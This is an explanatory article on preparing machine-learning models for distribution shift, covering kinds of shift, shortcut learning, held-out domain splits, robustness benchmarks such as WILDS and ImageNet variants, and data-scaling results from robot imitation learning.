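# Preparing machine-learning models for distribution shift before release: varied data, augmentation, simulation and stress tests

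## What distribution shift is and what can be done about it before release

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model that reads X-rays well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans may read them badly at another hospital, and a vision system that recognises cows in pastures may miss a cow on a beach. Developers can prepare for some of these failures before release by changing the training data and by testing the model under conditions that differ from those in training.

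### Training, testing and deployment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with the correct answer, or label, such as "cow". During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model's answers match the labels more often. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at an answer, so the model can use any pattern in the inputs that goes with the label.

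A model may also memorise its examples, so developers need to test it on data it has not seen. They usually split the collected data at random into a training set and a test set, then measure accuracy (the share of right answers) on the test set, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). If the accuracy is good enough, they deploy the model, which then starts to process inputs from real users, cameras or patients, usually with nobody to supply the right answers.

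A random split makes the test easier than it looks, because shuffling gives the training and test sets the same mix of hospitals, cameras and months, while next year's inputs may come from a different mix. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adds that shuffling destroys useful information, because once the sources are mixed, a developer can no longer see which patterns hold across them.

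Keeping the sources apart requires a word for them. A domain is a group of data from one setting, such as one hospital, one home, one camera or one month. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training domains, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from domains absent from training. A random split measures only in-distribution accuracy. (Researchers who compare models also speak of effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy would predict.)

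### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of an input with an answer: how often, say, a clinic sees a patient who has a cough and also has flu. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y) is how common each answer is. P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The standard names for shifts depend on which of these terms change and which stay the same.

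**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). For example, a model that learned to recognise household objects in daylight may have to work in the evening under a yellow lamp. The lamp changes the pixels, but the correct label for a mug is still "mug". The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the more drastic example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons.

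**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease outbreak is the usual example, since the disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without flu have a cough. When 1% of patients have flu, about 7% of those with a cough have it. When 20% of patients have flu, that figure rises to about 67%, so a model that learned the old odds will miss cases. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. They suspect that the true rate would be higher still, because the model would tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

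**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the right answer for the same input changes. For example, suppose a program learned to sort customer comments into praise and complaints from data in which "sick" meant ill or disgusting. Once younger customers start using "sick" as a compliment, the program will classify their praise as complaints. Dive into Deep Learning lists job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples of categories that change in this way, and notes that the names of soft drinks vary by region within the United States.

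A real change can involve more than one kind of shift. A hospital that replaces its scanner in the middle of a flu season undergoes both covariate shift and label shift, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyzes sequences of such shifts mathematically. Everyday descriptions of a shift don't identify its kind. Course notes on distribution shift from the University of Pennsylvania treat changes over time, between environments and between groups of people as a mostly separate way of classifying shifts. For example, the fact that data are from last year is compatible with any of the three kinds of shift described above.

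### Shortcuts, with a worked example

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it could guess reasonably well while learning little about pneumonia itself.

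A simple example shows why training produces this result. Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, using two cues. The first is the animal's shape, which a fence or another animal sometimes hides, so it gives the right label 90% of the time everywhere. The second is the background, green or sandy, which gives the right label 95% of the time in photographs from the countryside. In photographs from zoos, where either animal may stand on either surface, the background is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

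| Cue | Countryside | Zoo | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

A model trained only on countryside photographs learns to rely on the background. If the errors of the two cues are independent, combining background and shape is no more accurate on such photographs than using the background alone. When the cues disagree, the background is right about 68% of the time, so the most accurate policy is to follow it always. The resulting model scores 95% on a random test split and 50% at the zoo. A team that looked only at the test split would prefer it to a model that used shape and scored 90%.

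If the team adds an equal number of zoo photographs, the background's accuracy over the pooled data falls to 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. Shape is still 90% accurate, so training now favours shape, and the model scores 90% in both places. Its accuracy falls five percentage points in the countryside and rises forty at the zoo. Fewer zoo photographs would also be enough in this example, because the background's accuracy drops below 90% once they make up more than a ninth of the total.

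By the same arithmetic, a second domain would not help if the background were right 90% of the time in one domain and 95% in the other, because it would still predict the label better than shape in the pooled data. Arjovsky and colleagues tested a case like this with images of handwritten digits. The model had to sort digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reading of the digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A model trained in the ordinary way on both training domains reached 87.4% accuracy there but 17.1% in the test domain, far worse than guessing. A model that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test domain.

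A subtler failure arises when the model can tell the domains apart. If the zoo photographs all show a particular railing, the model can use shape when the railing is present and background when it is absent. This gives an average accuracy of 92.5% on the pooled data, better than shape alone. But at a livestock show with no railings, the model would again rely on the background, in this case the floor. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with medical images. Adding data from a second hospital could lower performance, even when it made the training data more like the test data, because features specific to each hospital's images had become a clue to the disease.

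### Coverage and shortcut-breaking

Varied training data can therefore help for two separate reasons. It can cover the kinds of cases the model will be used on, and it can break shortcuts by making a misleading cue too unreliable to be useful. The zoo photographs helped in both ways, since they showed cows on sand and also made the background an unreliable cue.

Training data can provide coverage or break shortcuts without doing both. Adding countryside photographs taken at dusk will teach the model to cope with poor light, but the model will still rely on green and beige. A model trained on countryside and zoo photographs together has a fair chance of recognising a cow in snow if it goes by shape, even though neither domain contained snow.

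*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formalises a similar distinction. Diversity shift occurs when some features appear in only one of two datasets, and correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both but its link to the label differs. Roughly, coverage remedies diversity shift and shortcut-breaking remedies correlation shift. To measure the two shifts, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which dataset an example came from, then sort the features it relies on by whether both datasets contain them. Most of the research datasets they measured showed mainly one type. They also found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a later variant that looks much the same to people. Inspecting a sample by eye may therefore miss a shift that matters to a model. However, the measurement needs labelled examples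 from both datasets, and before release a team may have few from the conditions where the model will be used.

A robot experiment shows how added data can break a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on one task filmed from one camera position and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the pairing, the arm tended to ignore its instructions and do the task it had been trained on from that camera position. Its success rate was 0.2. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, and the success rate rose to 0.75, even though the new data did not include the swapped pairings either. In simulation, they also raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint still identified the task, and success on new pairings dropped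 to zero.

### Why variety does not protect against concept shift

Coverage and shortcut-breaking both assume that the right answer for a given input is the same in use as in the training data. Concept shift violates this assumption, which Ye and colleagues build into their analysis as a fixed labelling rule. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which, from tomorrow, every "cat" counts as a "dog" and the reverse, while the photographs stay the same, so nothing in the inputs would reveal the change.

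The comment-sorting program has the same problem. If all its training comments date from before "sick" became a compliment, it will learn the old meaning, even if the comments come from a thousand websites. Shortcut-breaking doesn't help either, because the word was a proper cue whose meaning changed rather than a shortcut. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

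A broken shortcut can look like concept shift, since in both cases a link that the model learned has stopped holding. The difference is whether the correct label for the whole input has changed. A photograph of a cow on sand was always a photograph of a cow, so more photographs can fix the problem. For the comment "this is sick", the correct label has changed, and only newly labelled comments can fix that. The distinction is unclear for inputs of a kind that never occurred in training, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats the usual definition of concept shift as ill-defined there. A model can learn which meaning applies when if the training data contain both meanings and something that distinguishes them, such as the date or the neighbouring words, but it cannot learn a change that no training data reflect.

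### Four defences

Developers have four main ways to prepare a model for the shifts they can anticipate. They can collect training data from more domains. They can create more training examples, either by altering existing ones in ways that should keep the answer the same, such as darkening a photograph (data augmentation), or by having a generative model produce new ones. They can train the model in a simulator, often varying the simulator's appearance and physics at random (domain randomisation). And they can run stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions to find where the model's performance falls.

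Collected, altered and simulated data all change what a model learns, so each can add coverage or break shortcuts, but each can also introduce new shortcuts. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked on rendered test images but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. Roboticists call the drop in performance when a model trained in simulation is used in the real world the sim-to-real gap.

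Unlike the other methods, stress tests don't change the model. A stress test on zoo photographs would reveal the drop from 95% to 50%, but fixing it would take further training on better data. Developers could instead restrict where people use the model or hold back its release.

Some stress tests need more than a model and a folder of test images, because a deployed model is part of a production system, the live combination of servers, software and data feeds that serves real users. A staging environment is a copy of that system in which a team can test a candidate model without affecting users. It can expose faults that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, if the live software shrinks photographs differently from the software that prepared the training set, the team has accidentally created a covariate shift, which it may notice in staging. Because a staging environment has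 no real users, the team has to invent inputs or use replay, which means running the candidate on inputs recorded during an earlier deployment. Recorded inputs reflect only the users and conditions of that time.

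## Listing the expected shifts and setting aside data to test them

Before training starts, a team can list the changes it expects the model to encounter and set aside data that contain some of them. The order matters because once the model has trained on footage from a warehouse, the team can no longer use that warehouse to test how the model performs in a new one.

### The shift list

A shift list has one row for each expected change. The team goes through the conditions the system must handle and asks what could vary in each: place, time, device, user group or people's behavior. It then estimates how likely each change is and how serious a failure would be. The people who run a site often know more about this than the people who train the model, and maintenance schedules and old complaints also help. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) consulted specialists in this way to assemble *WILDS*,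 a collection of ten research datasets with realistic shifts. These include changes of camera, hospital, laboratory batch, country, year, customer and software project, which other teams could reasonably use as a checklist.

Suppose a company is building a camera system that stops a forklift when someone steps into its lane. Its list might look like this (the entries are invented):

| What varies | Expected change | Likelihood | Cost of failure | Data to hold out |
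|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Warehouses with other floors and shelving | Certain | High: missed people | Two whole warehouses |
| Time | Dark winter afternoons under lamps | Certain | High: missed people | November to January |
| Device | A replacement camera with a wider lens | Likely | Medium: false alarms | All footage from one camera model |
| User group | Visitors without reflective vests | Occasional | Very high | All footage of visitors |
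| Behaviour | Workers kneeling or carrying large boxes | Occasional | Very high | Staged recordings |

An online shop that recommends products would have different concerns:

| What varies | Expected change | Likelihood | Cost of failure | Data to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Launch in a new country | Planned | Medium: weak sales there | One existing country |
| Time | Customers buying gifts in December | Certain | High: the busiest weeks | The latest November and December |
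| Device | More shopping on phones, which show fewer items | Likely | Low | All phone sessions |
| User group | Customers with no purchase history | Certain | Medium | All records of some customers, tested from their first visit |
| Behaviour | Customers clicking whatever the new model puts first | Certain | High, but gradual | None in existing logs |

The last row describes a feedback loop, in which the model affects what customers see and therefore the data it later receives. Koh and colleagues left such cases out of WILDS. Existing logs record how customers responded to the old model's suggestions, so no split of them will reproduce the shift the new model causes.

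A team can rank the rows by multiplying each change's likelihood by its cost. A change with a 10% chance of costing $500,000 has an expected cost of $50,000, so it ranks above a change that is sure to happen and would cost $20,000. The numbers will be rough guesses, and for the forklift a team may rank first anything that could injure someone.

The list of expected shifts is a set of guesses to check against data, because some shifts do more harm together than separately and others that look threatening do little harm. On FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions of the world only when they also tested on later years. They also tested models that list the kinds of object in a driving scene and found no substantial drop across weather, times of day or locations, although earlier work had found drops on the same images for harder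 tasks, such as outlining each object.

### Splitting by site, device or month

Suppose the forklift company has footage from twelve warehouses. It could train on eight, use two for validation (comparing versions of the model and adjusting its settings) and keep two for the final test. It should also set aside some footage from the eight training warehouses to measure in-distribution accuracy.

The same approach works for other shifts on the list. To prepare for a new camera, the team holds out every image from one camera model, and to prepare for new customers, it holds out all the records of some customers. For changes over time, the test data should be more recent than the training data. In FMoW, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. If the team expects a new warehouse to open in winter, the best test is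 winter footage from a warehouse that isn't in the training data.

A random split can give a very different answer. One of the WILDS datasets requires a model to predict the results of 128 laboratory tests from the structure of a molecule. When Koh and colleagues held out whole families of molecules with the same core structure, the model's average precision, a score out of 100, was 27.2. When they shuffled the molecules at random, it was 34.4. A chemist who relied on the shuffled test would have expected a score about a quarter higher than the model achieved on new families. (The two tests use different molecules, so some of the difference may come from how hard those molecules are.)

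### Leakage and tuning

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model before the test. For example, a warehouse camera that takes a picture every second produces long runs of nearly identical images. A random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can score well by memorizing the training images. Putting all footage from the same warehouse in the same set prevents this.

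Information about the test can leak into a model in other ways, even after a careful split. If the shop describes each product by its total sales to date, and computes the total in January, then a model tested on December receives inputs that already include December's sales. The team has to compute every input using only the data available at the time of the prediction. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual rules require an unseen test domain but don't address models that start from weights learned on other data, which may resemble the test domain. The problem is worse for models trained on much of the web, because their training sets may contain the test data itself.

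Tuning on the test domain also leaks information, even if the model never trains on it. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70% in new warehouses, and chance moves each measured score by about two percentage points. The best of the twenty scores will be about 74% on average. If the team reports that score, it overstates the accuracy by about four points, though none of its changes improved accuracy. It may also have picked settings that suit only those two warehouses.

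This is why the company needs separate validation warehouses. Koh and colleagues tell developers to tune on the validation domains and save the test domains for the final evaluation, especially where the test set covers a single hospital. They found that models chosen on unfamiliar validation domains performed at least as well out of distribution as models chosen on familiar ones. However, they note that the earlier *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found the reverse on datasets with fewer and less similar domains. A team should at least state which kind of validation domain it used.

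### The gap and worst-group accuracy

The simplest measure of the damage from a shift is the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Two WILDS datasets show how large it can be. iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and the model must identify the animal, if there is one, from 182 categories. Camelyon17 contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model must say whether each contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained image networks standard in 2020 and tested them on images from cameras and a hospital not used in training.

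| Dataset | Measure | Familiar domains | New domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 22.9 |

(F1 is a score that falls both when a model misses a species and when it reports one wrongly. Macro F1 averages it over all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.)

The gap in performance between familiar and new domains can mislead if the new domains are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat, which is more difficult where farmers plant densely. A model would do worse on those fields even if it had trained on them. To separate the two effects, they replaced some of the training images with images from the new countries and tested the resulting model on those countries. It scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for a model trained without those images, so unfamiliarity accounted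 for most of the gap. A team with some labelled data from the new domain can make the same comparison.

High average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one group. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless, average accuracy was 92.2%. Koh and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mentioned each of eight demographic groups, and the lowest figure was 56.0%. When there are thousands of groups, such as individual customers, the lowest figure is mostly noise. For a dataset of product reviews, they therefore reported the accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers, which was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%.

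### Test sets built from ImageNet

Much of the research on robustness uses variants of ImageNet. Researchers train a model on the original photographs and test it on images that differ in some particular way.

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They took ImageNet's validation photographs and damaged them with software, using fifteen main types of corruption at five levels of severity. The types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Four extra types are meant for validation. For each corruption c, they compare the model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

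corruption error(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

Here E(s,c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. If a model gets 40% of foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the corruption error for fog is 0.5, usually written as 50. The mean over the fifteen types is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the harder corruptions from dominating the mean.

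The other variants contain new images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, give these descriptions and sizes:

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by imitating the original procedure | Three versions of 10,000 images |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys and video-game images | 30,000 images in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50,889 images in 1,000 classes |
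| ObjectNet | Objects photographed from unusual viewpoints | 18,574 images in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet |

These sets are convenient, but Koh and colleagues warn that a model can be robust to artificial corruptions and still fail when the source of the images changes. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a new warehouse.

### Effective robustness and the linear relation

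A model can do better on new domains because it is better at the task everywhere, or because the shift harms it less. Effective robustness separates these. A researcher takes a set of ordinary models, plots their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy, and fits a line. The line gives a prediction for any new model:

effective robustness = observed out-of-distribution accuracy − accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

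Suppose ordinary models that score 80% in familiar warehouses score about 60% in new ones. A new model that scores 80% in familiar warehouses and 66% in new ones has an effective robustness of 66 − 60 = 6 percentage points. Another model scores 85% in familiar warehouses and 66% in new ones, which matches the value on the line for ordinary models. Its effective robustness is zero, though it works as well in new warehouses as the other model. The measure helps researchers see what a training method has done, but a company choosing between these two models for new warehouses has no reason to prefer either.

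The calculation only makes sense if ordinary models fall near a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. For many shifts the fit was almost perfect. R² (which is 1 when every point lies on the line) was 0.996 among 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for FMoW's satellite images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same domains generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

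The relation is linear only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Without it, the line through the points would bend as it approached 100%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any given boundary, so this movement hardly affects the answers. What remains is roughly

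probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(in-distribution accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to about 72% and one with 95% falls to about 88%. The argument depends on the direction of the shift being unrelated to the classifiers. This is doubtful when models have learned a shortcut, because the shift may alter the cue they rely on.

Pretraining on other data sometimes changes how accuracy on the original distribution relates to accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend on iWildCam from networks trained on iWildCam alone, but both kinds followed the same trend on FMoW. They suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with wildlife camera images but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

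### Where the relation breaks down

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. In-distribution accuracy was almost useless for telling the good models from the bad. The new hospital's images can't be intrinsically very difficult, since some models did so well on them. The relation was also weak (R² of 0.44) when they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

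In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and looked only at versions trained for ten passes, which is closer to what earlier studies had done. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. In such cases,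 a team that chooses its model by in-distribution accuracy will reject the versions that would work best elsewhere.

Pooling the test cases can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of similar examples on which the linear relation fails. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new-domain examples that the most accurate models tend to get wrong. MIT reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. The search is designed to find failures, so 75% is an extreme figure rather than a typical one. The researchers excluded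 the examples that models got wrong most often, so that the groups would not consist just of difficult cases.

Earlier in 2025, Salaudeen and three co-authors argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets show the relation because they contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. If so, the near-perfect fits reflect researchers' choice of test sets more than the shifts a product will meet. A team with its own shift list is safer measuring accuracy on held-out domains than inferring it from familiar ones.

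### Concept shift in tabular data

The evidence so far comes mostly from images, where the correct label usually depends only on what the picture shows. Tables of customers, patients or journeys, by contrast, often omit something that affects the label. For example, two people may have the same age, education and occupation in a census table but live in places with very different wages. A model trained in one place to predict who earns more than $50,000 will therefore be subject to concept shift in the other.

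Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a testbed called WhyShift to find out how common this is. They used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, training models in one place or period and testing them in another. They then estimated how much of each loss came from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. There were 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of them, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 80%.)

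| Trained on | Tested on | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of the linear relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York | Taxi trips, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California | Income, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Income, mostly younger Californians | Income, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Most of the natural shifts Liu and colleagues found were of the other kind, so they constructed the last pair by changing only the mix of ages. The linear relation was fairly strong in that pair and much weaker in the other two. The ranking of training methods also changed from one shift to another, so the best method in one state was not a safe choice for the next.

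For each row, someone drawing up a shift list should therefore also ask whether anything outside the recorded data affects the answer and could change. If so, the team can try to record it. If that isn't possible, the team will need labelled examples from the new setting. Liu and colleagues report that even a small labelled validation set from the new setting helps a good deal. To look for the cases most in need of labels, they fit one model to each setting, compare the two on the kinds of people found in both, and use a small decision tree to describe where the predictions differ most. The models for California and Puerto Rico differed greatly in their predictions for college-educated people in business and education jobs.

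### Predicting accuracy without labels

A team may have plenty of inputs from a new setting, such as a week of footage from a new customer's warehouse, but no labels for them. Developers can use several methods to try to estimate a model's accuracy on these inputs without labeling them. In one of the simplest, the developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. Another method compares the answers of several models, on the theory that models that agree are more likely to be right.

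Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order). On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7, and the confidence threshold scored 0.951. On iWildCam, none reached 0.7. On Camelyon17, the confidence threshold scored 0.296 and the agreement method scored −0.637, so a team using the agreement method to choose a model would have tended to prefer the worse ones.

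Shortcuts are a likely cause of the worst results. Yu and colleagues describe models that learned from a set of celebrity portraits to associate blond hair with women. These models tended to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method based on confidence would count these errors as correct. For the new warehouse, the company would therefore do better to label a sample of the footage by hand.

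## Collecting training data from many settings

After setting aside its test data, a team with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more training examples from each setting and collecting from more settings. The forklift company, for instance, could film for thirty days in each of two warehouses or for two days in each of thirty.

Experiments with robot arms give the clearest evidence on this choice, because researchers who record their own training data can decide how many rooms, objects and examples to include, then test the robot in a room it has never seen. The results mostly favour more settings, although a 2026 experiment found little benefit. A model still needs a minimum number of examples from each setting.

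### Thirty-two environments

In imitation learning, a robot learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. For each camera image, the robot's model learns to output roughly the movement the person made. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which let them work in many ordinary places without moving a robot.

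They concentrated on two tasks. In one, the arm picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a coaster (the cap stayed on during the tests). In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad. For each task they built three datasets: one with 32 objects in a single environment, one with a single object in 32 environments, and one with 32 environments, each with its own object. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object or environment and discarded the few that their software could not track.

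The researchers trained 21 models on each dataset, using between 1 and 32 of the objects or environments and between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. Each model had 40 trials with objects or environments absent from its training data. A tester awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and the model's score was its total points divided by the maximum possible, giving a number between 0 and 1. To keep the comparison fair, the testers ran the models in shuffled order from identical starting positions.

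Each row below uses about 900 demonstrations, so the published scores can be compared at a similar amount of training data. The tests took place in new environments with new objects.

| Training environments, each with its own object | Demonstrations from each | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 110 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | about 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 | about 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Quadrupling the number of environments raised the score by about 0.2 on one task and 0.3 on the other, without extra demonstrations. Adding demonstrations in the same eight environments had no such effect. The pouring score was 0.69 with about 28 demonstrations from each environment and 0.63 with all the demonstrations, a difference that is probably due to chance.

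Collecting a limited number of demonstrations from too many environments may hurt performance. With only about 110 demonstrations in total, the pouring model scored 0.55 with 8 environments and 0.44 with 32, which left three or four demonstrations per environment. On the mouse task, however, the score was higher with 32 environments (0.70) than with 8 (0.40), and Lin and colleagues regard results from so few demonstrations as unreliable.

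The robot handled new objects better than new environments. Eight training objects were enough for a score of about 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in a familiar place, while eight training environments gave scores of 0.69 and 0.60 in unfamiliar places. A team can therefore expect to need different amounts of variety for different shifts on its list.

### The power law

Lin and colleagues looked for a formula that relates the number of settings to the remaining error. They defined the gap as 1 minus the score, so a perfect robot has a gap of 0. In a power law, the gap depends on the number of settings n in this way:

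gap = β × n^α

Here β is a constant, and the exponent α is negative when more settings help. Each time n doubles, the gap shrinks by the same factor.

Some invented numbers show what this means for a budget. Suppose the gap is 0.40 with 4 environments and the exponent is −0.5. Because n^−0.5 is 1 divided by the square root of n, β must be 0.8. Four times as many environments will then halve the gap:

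| Environments | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 / 2 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.8 / 4 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.8 / 8 | 0.10 |

Halving the gap takes 12 new environments, and halving it again takes another 48. A fifth environment would reduce the gap by about 0.04, while a sixty-fifth would reduce it by less than 0.001. A team that can add only a few sites benefits most from them if it has few to begin with.

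Lin and colleagues found that the gap roughly followed a power law in the number of objects, the number of environments, and the number of environments with their own objects. When each environment had its own objects, their scores imply exponents of about −0.58 for pouring and −0.68 for the mouse task. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations when the environments and objects were fixed, because performance rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

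Each of these curves is fitted to six points, so long extrapolations are risky. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object, about 37 times as many as they tested, and they left that prediction for others to check. The same fitted line gives a gap of about 1.26 for a single environment, although the gap cannot exceed 1. They also left out a term for errors that no amount of data removes, because six points were too few to estimate a third unknown. If there are such errors, the real curve will flatten before it reaches 0.99.

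### The resulting recipe

Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per environment, which suggests how many to collect. The totals were about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations for 8, 16 and 32 environments. Lin and colleagues also tried putting four objects in each environment, which helped when there were few environments but made almost no difference once there were 16.

They therefore recommend about 32 environments with one object in each and 50 demonstrations of each object. They tested this approach on two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In 40 trials per task, in new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Success varied between environments. In one of the eight test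 environments, the robot managed the pouring task in only two of five attempts.

Lin and colleagues tested the recipe with only one learning algorithm and data from one kind of gripper, and each model learned a single task. They expect more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per setting. The results also depended on a vision network that had already been trained on a large collection of other images. When they trained the same network from scratch on the pouring data from 32 environments, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

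Some kinds of variety can make a model worse. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that adding tasks helped more than adding demonstrations of each task, but that differences between demonstrators could hinder learning. People work at different speeds, so the training data may pair the same scene with both a fast movement and a slow one. Correcting for speed improved performance substantially, although it would not suit a task such as table tennis, where speed matters. Lin and colleagues likewise advise data collectors to agree on how to do a task and how long to take. The forklift company could similarly film in many warehouses but give every labeller the same instructions about what counts as a person in the lane.

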